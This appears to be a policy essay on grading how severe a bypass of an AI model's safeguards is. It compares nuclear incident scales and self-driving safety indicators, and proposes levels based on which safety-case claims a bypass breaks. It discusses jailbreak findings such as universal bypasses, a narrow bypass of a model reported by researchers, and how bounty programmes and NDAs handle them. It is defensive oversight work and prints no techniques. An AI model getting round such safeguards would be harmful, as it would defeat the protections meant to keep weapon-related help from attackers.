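On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in a switchyard cut Sweden's Forsmark 1 reactor off from the grid. The voltage from its generators jumped to about 120% of normal, which knocked out two of the four battery-backed power supplies. Without them, two of the four diesel generators could not supply their circuits, and the control room lost many of its readings. The operators restored power to these circuits by hand after 22 minutes. According to *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a report by Sweden's two nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, the core had enough cooling throughout and no radioactivity escaped.

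The IAEA's manual rates an unnamed event with the same details. The challenge was a reactor shutdown, an expected event. The plant's rules allowed it to run for a limited time with two of the four circuits unavailable, so the protection was at the permitted minimum. That gives Level 1 or 2, and the IAEA chooses Level 1 because all the cooling systems were available once the operators had switched the power over. It then adds a level for a common cause, making the rating Level 2, because the same surge could easily have disabled all four power supplies. The Laka Foundation's copy of the event record for Forsmark gives the same reason for Level 2.

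The IAEA also rates the weakness that the event exposed. If the plant had lost grid power completely during such a surge, none of the generators could have supplied it automatically, and the operators would have had about 40 minutes to connect them by hand. In its manual, the IAEA describes this protection as "just adequate" and rates the weakness Level 1, although the manual's general guidance calls for Level 2 in such a case. The choice does not affect the final rating, which is the higher of the two results.

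The core at Forsmark never lacked cooling, so a former construction manager there seems to have exaggerated in calling the event "as close as you can get to a nuclear meltdown" (DW, *Swedish Nuclear Scare Reignites German Atomic Questions*, 2006). But the event considerably damaged the safety argument. SKI and SSI write that the plant's safety analysis did not cover such an event. The European Nuclear Society notes that the plant had replaced older equipment with new electronic units and tested each unit separately, but never all of them together.

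The Swedish regulator kept Forsmark 1 shut until 29 September. Oskarshamn 1, which had a similar power system, stayed shut from early August until January 2007, though nothing had gone wrong there. In the terms used for AI safeguards, the consequence severity was zero, but the argument severity was high enough to keep two reactors shut. INES, which the IAEA intends only for communication, did not determine this response. The regulator used a separate classification to decide that Forsmark 1 needed permission to restart.

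Raters can apply INES quickly because the safety case already lists the challenges and how often to expect them, and the operating rules specify which equipment has to work. More than 60 countries have also appointed national officers to publish the ratings.

Developers of AI safeguards have published nothing comparable. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations. Rating this on INES would require knowing how often a contractor could be expected to seek help with a weapon, and whether the remaining safeguards would have been enough. The rating would be Level 3 if such attempts were expected and the other safeguards were inadequate, or Level 1 if attempts were unlikely. Because Anthropic had exempted this traffic, it could also argue that it stayed within its own operating rules, which would make the rating Level 0.

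### How American inspectors colour a finding

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each failing that its inspectors find at a power plant a colour. For most reactor safety problems, the colour depends on how much the failing raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. The NRC sets out these bands in its *Significance Determination Process* (2026):

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency per year | What it means |
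|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low significance; the plant fully meets its safety objectives |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low significance; minimal loss of safety margin |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate significance; significant loss of safety margin |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High significance; possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

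The NRC has a second set of bands for large, early releases of radioactivity, with limits ten times lower.

The increase depends on how long the fault lasted. For example, suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year, and a faulty pump raises it to 8 in 100,000 for as long as the fault exists. If the pump is faulty for 30 days, the increase is 0.00006 × 30/365, or about 5 in a million, which is white. If the operator fixes it after five days, the increase is about 0.8 in a million, which is green. After 90 days it would be about 15 in a million, which is yellow. (These figures are invented.)

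The NRC explained in its 2000 manual that it considers every challenge that could have occurred while the equipment was faulty, including those that never did. The colour therefore does not measure how close the plant came to an accident on a particular day.

An NRC letter to one plant's operator shows how the method treats a failure that did no harm. During an outage, the reactor lost the system that cools it while it is shut down. Staff restored the cooling well before the water could boil, so there was "no actual safety consequence". The NRC still gave the failure a preliminary rating above green, which means that the estimated increase in risk exceeded one in a million for core damage, or one in ten million for a large early release. No automatic system was available to inject water at that stage of the outage, and the containment around the reactor was not functional. With so few backups,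 the plant depended heavily on its staff responding quickly.

The NRC combines the colours with other performance indicators to decide how closely to supervise a plant. A green finding leaves the plant under the normal inspection programme, and a more serious one can bring extra inspections. Historically, one white finding has led to a limited extra inspection, a yellow one to a broader inspection, and a red one to a review of the whole plant's performance.

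The NRC rates only problems that result from the operator's poor performance. A broken pump does not count as poor performance, but failing to write an adequate maintenance procedure for it does. If nobody was at fault, the NRC deals with the problem through other processes. An AI developer that copied this rule would not assign a colour to a bypass that competent testers could not have been expected to find, however dangerous it was.

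The method relies on detailed risk models of individual plants. Damage to a reactor's core is too rare for anyone to measure a chance of one in 100,000 directly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which they have observed for decades. The models aren't perfect, but good enough for the NRC to sort findings into bands that are each ten times as wide as the last.

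The nearest equivalent for AI safeguards is the uplift model, but its inputs are much less certain. The top of Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is almost 90 times the bottom. That range would cover nearly two of the NRC's bands, so one competent rater could rate a bypass white while another rated the same bypass red.

Numerical bands also keep a scale stable when its wording changes. In the 2011 version of the rules, the NRC described a yellow finding as having "substantial" significance. It now says "moderate", but the numerical limits are the same. Anthropic's draft scale for bypasses doesn't state how much harm any level represents, so a similar change in wording could change its ratings.

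The NRC's inspectors make the first assessment, and a panel reviews any finding that may be above green. This means the plant operator doesn't decide the rating, but the process is slow, with a target of 255 days for the final decision. An AI developer with a one-month grace period would need at least a provisional rating much sooner.

### Safety performance indicators for self-driving vehicles

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. Its core chapters set out what a safety case for these products should contain. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that a safety case can fail because its evidence is weak, a subclaim is missing, or an assumption stops being true when the environment changes. Developers use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect such failures during development and on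 the road.

Aaron Kane and the safety engineer Philip Koopman give a precise definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI) in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). An SPI consists of a measurement and a limit, and must be attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false.

One of their examples is a camera that fails to detect 1% of the pedestrians in front of it. This figure isn't an SPI, because nobody can tell whether 1% is good enough without knowing how well the vehicle's other sensors make up for the camera's mistakes. Smooth cornering may please passengers but have nothing to do with crashes, so it isn't an SPI either, unless the safety case contains a claim that depends on it.

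Suppose the developer works out that the argument holds as long as the camera misses no more than 2% of pedestrians. If road tests show that it misses 3%, the claim is false, even if the radar detected all of those pedestrians and no car hit anybody. The developer has learned that the vehicle depends more on its radar than the safety case says, and can repair the camera or the argument before somebody gets hurt.

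Crossing a limit doesn't always require the developer to stop the vehicle. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident could be the one allowed, so the developer has to look at the record of the whole fleet. If the fleet has driven 100 million kilometres and incidents happen at random at the permitted rate, the chance of at least one is 63%, the chance of three or more is 8%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. One incident is therefore very little evidence against the safety case's claim, but five would be strong evidence.

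The method requires less judgement after a failure than INES or the NRC's process, because the developer has already chosen the limit. However, it works only if the developer can measure how often failures occur. A company that runs a fleet of cars knows how far they have driven and will normally find out if one hits somebody. An AI developer knows how many requests it receives, but it may not notice a successful bypass that looks like an ordinary conversation. If it records no bypasses, the safeguards may be working, or it may have failed to detect the bypasses.

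SPIs are better suited to claims about what the developer does. A developer could claim that its classifiers run on all traffic, measure each day the share they cover, and set the limit at 100%. This would have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers on the first day if the measurement included exempt traffic. Anthropic's 2025 forecast about public universal bypasses was already similar to an SPI. It had a measurement and a limit, but Anthropic didn't attach it to a claim about harm.

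### Why attackers change the calculation

These methods mostly deal with faults that happen by chance, whereas a bypass is a weakness that somebody has looked for and can use again. This is the main reason AI developers can't adopt these methods unchanged. The IAEA excludes malicious acts from INES.

The INES table relies on challenges being equally frequent whether or not the protection works. The grid is no more likely to fail on a day when the generators are broken. But attackers are more likely to try when they hear that the safeguards have a hole. Suppose a safeguard is inadequate against a type of attack that almost nobody attempts. This would be at Level 1, because the challenge is unlikely and hasn't happened. If somebody then publishes a method that makes the attack easy, the challenge becomes expected and the same weakness is at Level 3, although the product hasn't changed.

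The NRC's calculation has a similar problem with time, because it treats challenges as random, whereas attackers can wait for an opportunity. If a pump is faulty for five days, the plant is exposed to about 1.4% of the year's random challenges. If a dozen people a year attempt an attack at random times, an average of 0.16 attempts will fall within a five-day gap in the safeguards. If half of those people wait for a gap and then act at once, at least six attempts will fall within it, more than 36 times as many.

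The fleet calculation assumes that one incident doesn't make the next more likely. Nobody learns how to make other cars brake too late when one car does, but a user who finds a bypass can repeat it within minutes, use it on other products that share the weakness, and tell thousands of people how it works. One confirmed bypass may therefore be enough to show that the future rate will exceed the limit.

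Of the failures described here, the one at Forsmark is the most similar to a bypass, because a single surge could have defeated several layers that were supposed to back each other up. But a short circuit caused the surge, and the operators could reasonably expect not to see another one soon, whereas an attacker with a bypass can cause the equivalent whenever he likes.

### The NRC's separate scale for security

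The NRC faced this difference too, because people may try to sabotage a nuclear plant. In *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2025), its staff explained that they could not calculate the change in core-damage frequency from a security failing, because they couldn't estimate how often attackers would strike or how often guards would fail without making unrealistic assumptions. The cautious alternative, assuming that an attack is certain, would greatly overstate the risk.

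Since July 2026, inspectors have therefore used the table in the *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) for most failings in a plant's physical security. Like CVSS, it combines how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness with how much damage this would do:

| Impact on the plant's security | Hard to exploit (I) | Moderately easy (II) | Easy (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
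| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

A weakness's exploitability is Level I if attackers could not readily observe or predict it, Level II if people with access to the site could identify it, and Level III if anyone could find it from public information. Inspectors also consider how long the weakness has existed, with under 30 days counting as Level I and more than a year as Level III. If several criteria apply, inspectors average the levels for exploitability but use the highest level for impact.

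The NRC revised the process partly because its staff had disagreed about a finding in 2022. A member of the public had entered a plant's protected area through an unlocked door, and guards detected the intruder immediately. Some staff thought the rules supported a white finding, while others thought they supported a green one. After considerable effort, they settled on green. One example of low impact in the new rules is an intruder whom guards identify immediately, so the finding would be green no matter how easy the door was to find.

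The NRC treats lasting weaknesses as more serious than isolated mistakes. Its *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that attackers can find a flaw in a plant's procedures and plan an attack around it, but usually can't predict when a guard will make an error. Most bypasses of AI safeguards are like flawed procedures because they keep working until the developer fixes them.

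For unguarded openings, such as a pipe or tunnel into the protected area, inspectors count the barriers and detection systems between the opening and a complete set of targets. The finding is green if at least two remain, white if one remains, and yellow if none remain. An opening created by less than seven days of unplanned work is green regardless of the count. A steel door with an alarm attached counts as one barrier, because the two are in the same place. Inspectors count a barrier only if the plant's security staff check or monitor it.

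AI developers could count their safeguards in much the same way. Two classifiers fooled by the same wording would count as one, and a monitoring system that nobody checks wouldn't count. To use the rule, a developer would have to test a new bypass against each safeguard separately, but wouldn't need to estimate the number of attackers.

Averaging the exploitability criteria would work less well. Suppose somebody publishes a high-impact bypass a week after a model's release. It would be Level III on one criterion because the method is public, but Level I on another because the weakness has existed for only a week. The average is Level II, which makes the finding white instead of yellow. Treating a recent weakness as less dangerous makes sense for a nuclear plant, because a saboteur may need months to plan an attack. But someone who copies a published bypass may need only a few minutes, so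 the age of the weakness makes almost no difference.

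## Could severity be read from the claims a bypass breaks?

The nuclear event scale and the performance indicators for self-driving cars both rely on a safety case written before the failure. An AI developer with a safety case could similarly look up which claims a bypass breaks and rate the bypass by how much of the argument is left. Nobody seems to have published such a scale for AI safeguards, but two documents contain parts of one.

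### Two proposals that come close

Ortega (2025) proposes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that the United States require a "national security case" before a developer releases a leading model. This is a safety case limited to extreme threats, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Any event that weakens one of its claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

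In one of Ortega's examples, a developer claims that its model can't meaningfully help a technical person without cybersecurity training to intercept the communications of critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that somebody is using the model to coach them through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer has to report the event, whether or not the attack succeeds.

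Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harms. If a company learns that its model will help attack a water treatment plant, and nobody on duty knows much about water treatment, the staff may struggle to judge what is plausible. With a national security case, the company has done much of that thinking in advance. Nuclear operators already report events in a similar way. In 2024, one notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core was about to melt.

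Ortega's definition only separates incidents from other events, so an event that slightly weakens a minor claim and one that defeats the whole argument both count as incidents. Ortega also does not say how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. This omission matters a great deal for bypasses, because one quick success by a novice may be luck.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who have signed it to explain, for each general-purpose AI model it covers, why the risks are acceptable and how large the safety margins are. The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, or something else has "materially undermined" the explanation, the developer must update its report. Possible grounds for an update include near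 misses and developments that cast doubt on whether the developer's tests represent the real world.

A developer could list, for instance, "a universal bypass stays public for more than two weeks", and so decide that such a bypass matters before anyone finds one. But the code has no grades between an explanation that holds and one that is materially undermined.

### Five steps and five levels

The procedure below is an illustration that combines these ideas with the claim tree of Clymer and colleagues. No developer or regulator uses it.

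1. Reproduce the bypass and, as CNAS recommends, try variants of it and run it against other companies' models.
2. Find the claims that the bypass touches.
3. Recompute the risk estimate with the new evasion cost. UK AISI describes the example safety case as using a continuous signal of risk after release, so a developer that follows it would already have the necessary model and data.
4. Check what the other safeguards still support. If a claim is false, check whether a weaker version of it is true and would be enough.
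5. Assign a level.

| Level | State of the argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bypass touches no claim | An outsider needs 55 hours, and the red team needed 50 |
| 1 | Some evidence is weaker, but the rest still supports every claim | The grader misjudged a few answers in one of several tests |
| 2 | A supporting claim is false, but the developer can still justify the top-level claim | A filter blocks 97% of harmful requests instead of 98%, and the risk estimate stays below the threshold |
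| 3 | The developer can no longer justify the top-level claim, which may still be true | The red team tested a different filter from the public one |
| 4 | The risk estimate is above the threshold | Anyone can use a universal bypass at no cost |

Under the strict rules for assurance cases that Bloomfield and his colleagues use, a false claim leaves every claim above it unsupported. A developer can therefore assign Level 2 only if it can repair the argument at once with evidence it already has. If the repair needs a new test, the bypass is at Level 3 until the developer has the results.

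Levels 1 to 3 measure argument severity. Level 4 adds consequence severity and ranks highest because somebody may get hurt. A Level 4 bypass doesn't necessarily do more damage to the argument. It might take only an afternoon of retraining to fix, while a mismatched filter at Level 3 could take months of testing.

The developer should assign the level as if nobody would repair the bypass. In the worked example with invented figures, a free universal bypass raises uplift to 0.216 attacks a year if it stays open, against a threshold of 0.05. If the developer closes it within two weeks, the year's total is 0.043. A developer that relied on its promise to close the bypass that quickly could therefore argue that its safety case had allowed for a sudden collapse, that the total would stay under the threshold, and that the worst possible bypass belonged at Level 0. That promise is one of the least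 well-supported parts of the case. Clymer and colleagues call their figure of one month an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer would really need.

### Applying the levels

The table applies the levels to the three invented bypasses, a secret version of the universal one, and the bypass of Claude Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers reported. It also gives each a likely rating on Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. That scale covers only cyberattacks, so the table assumes that the invented novices are attempting one.

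| Finding | Uplift a year (threshold 0.05) | Claim-based level | Likely CJS level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields only what other tools already give | 0.036, unchanged | 0 or 1 | CJS-0 |
| Frees a tenth of the needed requests | 0.042 | 2 | CJS-1 or CJS-2 |
| Universal, free and public | 0.216 | 4 | CJS-4 |
| Universal, but known only to a trusted tester who needed as long as the red team predicted | 0.036, unchanged | 0 | CJS-2 or CJS-3 |
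| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | No estimate | 2 or 3 | CJS-0 |

The CJS ratings in the middle of the range are guesses. Those at the ends are more reliable because the cases resemble examples that Anthropic has rated itself. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of an attack on a website's database.

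The bypass that yields only freely available information is at Level 0 if it took about as much effort as the red team predicted. If an outsider needed ten minutes where the red team had needed days, the developer has some reason to doubt its testers, and the bypass is at Level 1. If the developer found that the testers had been careless throughout, the level would be higher still, although the answers would be equally harmless in all three cases.

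The red team's results implied that the safeguards triple the time an attack takes. The bypass that frees a tenth of the requests makes this supporting claim false, but uplift stays just below the threshold, so the top-level claim still holds. If 12 novices a year attempted an attack instead of ten, uplift would be 0.043 before the bypass and 0.051 after it, and the same bypass would be Level 4 instead of Level 2. It would also be Level 4 if the freed tenth included the requests that used to take attackers longest.

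This sensitivity is a weakness. Since nobody knows the number of attempts to within 20%, an honest developer might have to report "Level 2 to Level 4". A CJS rating would be steadier, but only because it leaves out the number of people who attempt an attack, which affects the harm.

Amazon's finding is hard to place because Anthropic's public statements are only a rough substitute for a safety case. The finding appears to contradict the statement about blocking exploits. If the top-level claim is "Fable 5 gives the public no unique offensive capabilities", Anthropic's tests of weaker models support it, and the finding is at Level 2. But if those tests don't show what the technique could do against harder targets, nobody could justify the top-level claim until someone tried the technique on such targets, and the finding would be at Level 3. It can't be at Level 4, because without a safety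 case there is no threshold to exceed.

Evidence about the other layers might have helped settle the matter. Level 2 would have been much easier to defend if Anthropic had shown that its offline monitoring would catch someone who kept using the technique.

### Where the two scales disagree

Amazon's finding can be rated CJS-0 on one scale and Level 2 or 3 on the other, and both ratings can be right. CJS-0 means that attackers gained nothing, while Level 2 or 3 means that Anthropic's account of its safeguards was wrong somewhere. Much of the dispute in June 2026 could have been about these two different things. A government official who had just learned that the safeguards missed something might reasonably worry about what else they missed, even if a weaker model could find this flaw.

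The scales disagree in the other direction about the secret universal bypass. If a skilled tester takes as long to find it as the safety case predicted, the bypass breaks no claim, so the level is 0. If somebody then leaks the technique, the level jumps to 4. The CJS rating is more useful here because it already gives some warning of what a leak would do.

CJS ratings miss faults in testing, while claim-based levels miss harms that no claim covers and don't reflect whether a technique also works on other companies' models. 0DIN gives a technique a higher score if it works on many models from many vendors. A claim-based level belongs to one safety case, so a technique that defeats ten companies' models would get ten separate levels, none of which would show that an attacker no longer had to look for a weakly defended model.

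### What the claims add

Claim-based levels would let a developer decide what counts as serious before it knows who has found a bypass or how embarrassing the news will be. The performance indicators for self-driving cars work the same way. A developer that has written "we will treat any bypass that takes a novice less than ten hours as a failure of this claim" can't easily argue later that eight hours is fine. It can change the limit, but it has to do so openly and explain why.

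A harmless finding would also get attention if it exposed bad testing. In the mismatched-filter example, a security team that sorted its work by CJS rating might handle the report last. Level 3 would indicate that the team has no evidence about the filter its customers are using.

Judging severity this way would also avoid alarm over bypasses that the safety case predicted. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That result would probably be severe if the safety case assumed that experts would need 50 hours. If the case instead assumed that experts need about six hours and novices far longer, and relied on account bans and fast repairs for the rest of the protection, the result would be at Level 0 and the developer could work on something else. A case that assumes six hours might still be weak,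 but critics should object when the developer publishes it, because one more bypass of the expected kind adds little to the objection.

### Developers that claim little

The most obvious objection is that a bypass would be rated less severe if the developer had claimed less. For Fable 5, Levels 2 and 3 rest on statements Anthropic made after Amazon's finding. At launch, Anthropic had said that no model can be made fully robust and that its safeguards erred on the side of caution. Judged against those two statements alone, the same finding would be at Level 0 or perhaps Level 1.

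Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to state its scope, and a developer could also narrow that scope. If the case covers only novices following one route to harm, a bypass that helps a trained chemist may fall outside it.

Ortega admits that the proposed incident rules would reward developers for making as few claims as possible. To counter this, a government body could review each safety case before release and require at least some high-level claims, such as that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. If a novice then used the model to write and spread malware, this would weaken that claim even if the case never mentioned malware. It would also weaken the claim that the developer had listed every important risk.

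This would stop a developer from escaping the scale altogether, but it wouldn't produce good ratings. A case with only a top-level claim has no supporting claims that could be false, so no failure could be rated Level 2. People could also disagree about what counts as "unacceptable". A more useful minimum for safeguards would include a numerical risk threshold, the effort an attacker needs, how closely the tested version matches the public one, and the time allowed for repairs.

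Some safety engineers might object to any such list. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because standards are rigid and a safety case should fit its system and change with it. The objection has force against rules about how to argue, but less against rules about which subjects the argument must cover, since developers could still support their claims on those subjects however they liked.

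### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, released in July 2026 with the AI Security Leaderboard, could serve as one compulsory claim. It sets out attacks that every leading model should withstand, defined as combinations of the techniques in FAR.AI's own tests, of which there are more than 100 million. To meet the standard, a developer must use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily discovered combination reliably produces practical help in any of the five fields that Timm and colleagues tested.

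Timm and colleagues contrast this minimum with a full safety case, which requires deep risk modelling and a comprehensive approach to security. They think a minimum is much easier to set because it only requires developers to adopt publicly described defences that several competitors already use. A company that fails can't reasonably claim that the task is impossible, but passing shows only that a company's model resists these particular attacks.

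If every safety case had to claim that the model met this standard, that claim would have been false for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, whatever xAI and Google had written about their safeguards. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard, which would give developers a reason to accept it.

However, the standard doesn't determine how severe a failure is, because it concerns attacks rather than the harm that a safety case addresses. An old model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon might fail every test in the standard and still pose almost no risk. FAR.AI's tests could also miss a narrow bypass like Amazon's, because they look only for universal bypasses. So the standard can prevent a developer from leaving well-known attacks out of its safety case, but the developer still has to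 supply the rest of the argument.

### Comparing developers

Even with a compulsory set of claims, ratings from different developers might not be comparable. Suppose two companies sell identical assistants with identical safeguards, but the first has a threshold of 0.05 extra attacks a year and the second 0.25. Somebody publishes the universal bypass, and uplift rises to 0.216 for both. That exceeds only the first company's threshold, so the first has a Level 4 failure and the second has a Level 2 failure, provided the rest of its argument holds. Anyone who saw only the ratings would think the second company had better safeguards.

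There is no common standard that would fix this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. FAR.AI similarly complains that AI companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of their own previous model.

One reply is that a claim-based level isn't meant for comparisons. A developer and its regulator use it to see what has happened to one argument. This is reasonable, but people will compare published numbers anyway. A regulator could solve part of the problem by setting the threshold itself.

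Another reply is to use an absolute harm scale as a floor, so that the final rating could never be lower than the CJS level. Anthropic similarly lets raters raise a calculated CJS level but not lower it. Both companies in the example would then be at 4, and the secret universal bypass would move from 0 to 2 or 3. The floor would not help with a bypass whose capability gain is zero, and it would have the same moving baseline as the CJS scale. Still, it would remove the worst results of a lenient threshold.

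A floor produces a single number with two meanings. A rating of 3 might describe a harmless bypass that showed months of testing had been useless, or a dangerous one that did not undermine the argument. The first calls for new tests, and the second for an urgent repair. It would be better to publish the two ratings side by side, as in "CJS-0, Level 3", which takes a few more words to explain but lets a reader tell what went wrong.

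### Safety cases that outsiders can't read

An outsider who finds a bypass can check parts of a CJS rating alone, for example by trying the same request on other models, but can't tell which claims the bypass breaks if the safety case is secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that companies evaluate reports of bypasses in private and use non-disclosure agreements that prevent researchers from publishing. Claim-based severity levels could make this worse. A company might even rewrite a claim after reading the report and then announce that the bypass hadn't broken any claims.

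The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* contains a partial answer. Signatories must give the European Union's AI Office their full report by the time they put the model on the market, although the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. They can redact only what national security law requires. Each update must include a date, a version number and a list of what changed and why, so the Office could see if a developer weakened a claim the week after somebody broke it.

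Everyone else gets a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since a list of the red team's blind spots would help attackers. But most of the claims in the example safety case would be safe to publish. An attacker learns nothing useful from "the tested safeguards are no stronger than the public ones". A company could publish such claims at release and share the sensitive evidence only with the regulator. Researchers could then at least say which claim they thought they had broken.

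### When the safety case is bad

The oldest criticism applies to safety cases in general. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned of confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is, so she thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. The Nimrod Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of the people who worked on it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of service, so they treated the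 task as paperwork.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a long record of red-team tests that found nothing. If it writes the claims in its safety case carelessly, a severity rating based on them will be unreliable. For example, a bypass could be rated Level 0 only because nobody thought to write down the claim it breaks.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They don't accuse AI researchers of aiming for this, and they acknowledge that the evaluation methods are rigorous. But their objection to arguments that start at release also matters for severity ratings. Suppose a bypass is dangerous mainly because the model learned things it had no need to know. A safety case that starts at release contains no claim about what the model learned, so the developer will conclude that a filter failed and repair it.

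They also say that the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, because safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. This is a fair warning about Ortega's proposal and the levels described here, because methods for judging accidents don't automatically work when somebody is trying to cause the failure.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss a stronger criticism from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's beliefs less accurate, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases are meant for collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development onwards.

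Rating bypasses against the claims could counteract some of the bias, because it brings in evidence from people who want the claims to be false. Bounty hunters are paid to break safeguards, which is close to what Leveson asks for. Somebody would also have to reread the safety case after every serious report. In November 2004, while the Nimrod safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on one of the aircraft without killing anyone. Judged by its consequences, the event was minor, but an engineer who had to say which claims it broke might have looked harder at the ducts, which probably ignited the fuel on another Nimrod two years later.

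A series of ratings could also reveal a bad safety case. If six of the first ten reported bypasses are rated Level 3, the developer's argument is probably a worse problem than any of the six. Ten ratings of Level 0 are harder to interpret, since they could mean that the developer understands its safeguards well or that its claims are too vague to break. A reader with access to the claims could usually tell which.

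But bypasses test only some of the claims in a safety case. A developer that reread its safety case only when somebody reported a bypass could miss a gap like the one in Anthropic's biological classifiers.

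## Who decides how severe a failure is, and what must follow?

The developer usually decides how serious a bypass of its own model's safeguards is and what to do about it. It knows the product best, but it also has the most to lose from a high severity rating. Laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report some failures, though mostly ones that have already caused harm.

### Developers grade their own failures

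Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined the leading developers' reporting rules in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a bypass. Both run bounty programmes for bypasses that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades each submission against a rubric that the researcher never sees. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing bypasses without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them.

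Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on buttons inside its product, which let a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form. Neither option has a place to describe the bypass method, which the company needs to understand, so both are nearly useless for reporting a universal bypass.

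Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a conflict of interest in this arrangement. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting to a universal bypass is embarrassing. Companies' rubrics also differ, so a bypass that one company puts in its top category might matter little to another. Their essay describes unanswered reports and disputed ratings, but no case in which a company knowingly rated a bypass too low. Such a case would be hard to document because the NDAs cover the messages that would prove it.

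They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own record of a danger could help plaintiffs prove negligence, so ignoring a report may look safer than grading it. As evidence, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that OpenAI testified for a bill limiting liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but it is weak evidence about why reports go unanswered, since OpenAI is one of the two companies that accept reports.

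Researchers also face legal risks. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developer's usage policies, and the usual promise not to sue security researchers may not cover bypasses if the company's security programme excludes them. Some researchers therefore publish their findings on social media, where attackers can read them before the company fixes the problem.

### Why developers want secrecy

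Developers have good safety reasons for secrecy, not just a wish to avoid embarrassment. A working bypass is dangerous until the company fixes it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers. Attackers might also learn from a very detailed rubric for biological weapons which pieces of information matter most.

Grading failures in house also has practical advantages. The developer can compare the bypassed model's answers with those of the same model without safeguards, search its logs for other users of the technique, and consult the confidential parts of its safety case. An outside grader would need access to all of this, and arranging it could take days while the bypass still worked.

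Anthropic applies different rules to cyberattacks. Its programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a bypass without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government restricted the model. Another possible explanation is that defenders can use reports of software flaws to patch the software, but have no comparable way to protect people from a published recipe for a toxin. That would justify keeping the recipe secret permanently, but not hiding the fact that a bypass existed once the company has fixed it.

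### A clearing house for bypasses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- NDAs should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period, and should let them inform governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Developers should publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. Ideally, a researcher could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include such cases in its published statistics.
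- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to look for one kind of attack.
- Developers should routinely share data on bypasses and the defences that work. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this, but the public doesn't know how much its members use it.

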